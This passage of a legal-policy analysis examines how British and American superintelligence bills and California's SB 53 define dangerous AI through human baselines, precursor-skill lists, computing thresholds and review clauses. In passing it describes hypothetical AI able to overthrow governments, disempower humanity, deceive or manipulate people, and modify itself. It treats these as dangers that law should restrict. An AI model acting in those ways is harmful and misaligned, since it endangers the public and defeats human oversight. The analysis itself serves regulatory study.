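The alternative limb of the Sanders-Casar definition works in much the same way. In the summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar said it covered AI able to disempower humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The release of 23 September that the Orlando Advocate reposted drops "undermining" and adds the destruction of humanity. Dropping "undermining" is sensible, because a system that spread convincing rumours about election fraud might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

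Whether a system could disempower humanity depends on how well humanity could resist, so the baseline in this limb also moves. The limb sets a much higher threshold than the British definition if a system must be able to overcome everyone on Earth, but only a somewhat higher one if being able to overthrow one government is enough.

The bill is therefore already close to the two-part test. If Congress passed a short amendment adding a reference date to the comparison of cognitive performance, the law would prohibit systems that outperform the people of that date, as well as systems that could overpower present-day people. Prosecutors would rely mostly on the fixed-date part, since a test score is much easier to prove than an ability to overpower humanity.

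### Lists of precursors

Both bills also restrict abilities that might lead to superintelligence. The May draft of the British bill has three lists, which it calls precursor resources, skills and accelerants. The home secretary must include computing power among the resources. The skills are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. The draft names only one accelerant, automated AI research.

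These lists make the definition of superintelligence less important than it seems. A developer can commit an offence by recklessly risking the development of a superintelligence, even if none is ever built. If the developer's work materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. Most prosecutions would probably depend on that improvement rather than on whether a system could defeat the army.

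"Material improvement" adds another baseline, which is what the system could do before. Under the rules on precautions, an improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in that system's capacity. If a small company's model rises from 5 to 15 per cent on a hacking test while a large company's model stays at 80, only the small company has made a material improvement. The draft partly corrects for this by requiring that the burden of precautions be proportionate to the risk. It does less about a developer who improves a model two points at a time, since an expert might not consider any single step meaningful.

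The American bill's list includes weapons design, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call. Without a narrower definition, "deceiving humans" could include a program bluffing at poker. The more careful British wording on manipulation covers only actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, and excludes opinions and other conduct protected by the right to free expression.

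Even a list of abilities can include an implicit human baseline. Roll Call reports that the American bill refers to systems that "uplift" weapons design. Uplift is measured against what users could have done without the system, so it depends on what other tools they have. OpenAI addresses this by specifying the tools available in 2021, and a statute would also need to specify a date.

### Who may extend the lists

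The British lists also follow a one-way rule. The home secretary may add skills but must include the four named in the draft, which only a new Act could remove. Added skills are easier to remove, because a power to make regulations normally includes a power to revoke them.

New skills need a vote of approval in Parliament. New resources need only the weaker "negative" procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House rejects them. The drafters apparently wanted a vote for new accelerants too, but the clause requiring it refers to its own subsection instead of the one containing the power. Read literally, the clause leaves new accelerants under the negative procedure. A court could correct such an obvious mistake. If it didn't, a minister could add an accelerant without a vote of approval, and intentionally working on it would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, the same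 as for building a superintelligence.

After a large cyberattack, the public might demand that ministers add anything connected with it to the list, while AI companies would argue that each new entry drove investment abroad. The draft requires ministers to tell Parliament which threats their precautions address and why they go no further than necessary. Ministers must review this assessment at least every six months, which is often enough to keep up with AI but would be demanding for a small department. The review does not cover the definition of superintelligence.

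### Computing thresholds and fixed lists

A developer knows before training whether it will cross a threshold based on computing power, whereas the other definitions require a forecast. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold for its presumption, and both American bills use one for advanced AI. The disadvantage is that the same number of operations produces a more capable system every year.

A fixed list of abilities lies in between. For instance, a law could prohibit any system that can break into an archived copy of a bank's network within 24 hours without human help. The test would involve no people, and its difficulty would never change. But, like a frozen human baseline, it would not account for better defences, and it would not cover dangers that nobody had thought to list.

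| Definition | Does the limit change without a new law? | Can a developer know before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No, though the same computing power buys more ability | Yes, usually | Misses efficient systems |
| Fixed list of abilities | No | Only by forecasting | Misses new dangers |
| List that ministers can extend | Yes, when they add to it | Only by forecasting | Pressure on ministers |
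| Ability to defeat the authorities | Yes, as their tools and skills change | No, because their weaknesses are secret | Hard to test safely |
| Fixed-date human baseline | No | Only by forecasting | Needs archived human scores |

These methods can work together because they apply at different times. Regulators can use computing power to identify which developers need supervision before training starts. Inspectors can use a list of abilities to know what to look for during training, and regulators can use a human baseline to decide whether the finished system is legal. This would also help prevent a sudden jump, because inspectors could intervene before the final score. Tom's Guide reports that under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department could order a potentially dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

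### Review clauses in AI laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires regular review of its definitions. It imposes safety and reporting duties on developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

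Under SB 53, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the computing threshold by regulation from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53's approach is slower but gives developers less reason to lobby the department, since it can't make the changes itself.

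SB 53 also requires the department to consider, among other criteria, whether developers can work out before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These would be good criteria for a superintelligence ban too. Under a moving baseline, developers can work this out before training only if the agency publishes its threshold well in advance. Under any human baseline, outsiders can verify the answer only if the agency lets them check the human scores.

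A duty to review a definition ends if the rule containing it is revoked. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, a threshold of 10^26 operations applied. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted a definition to replace that threshold. A review clause in a statute would have been harder to remove, but Congress could still ignore the recommendations. A superintelligence ban could guard against that by requiring Congress to vote on each recommendation within, say, 90 days, although a later Congress could change its own procedures.
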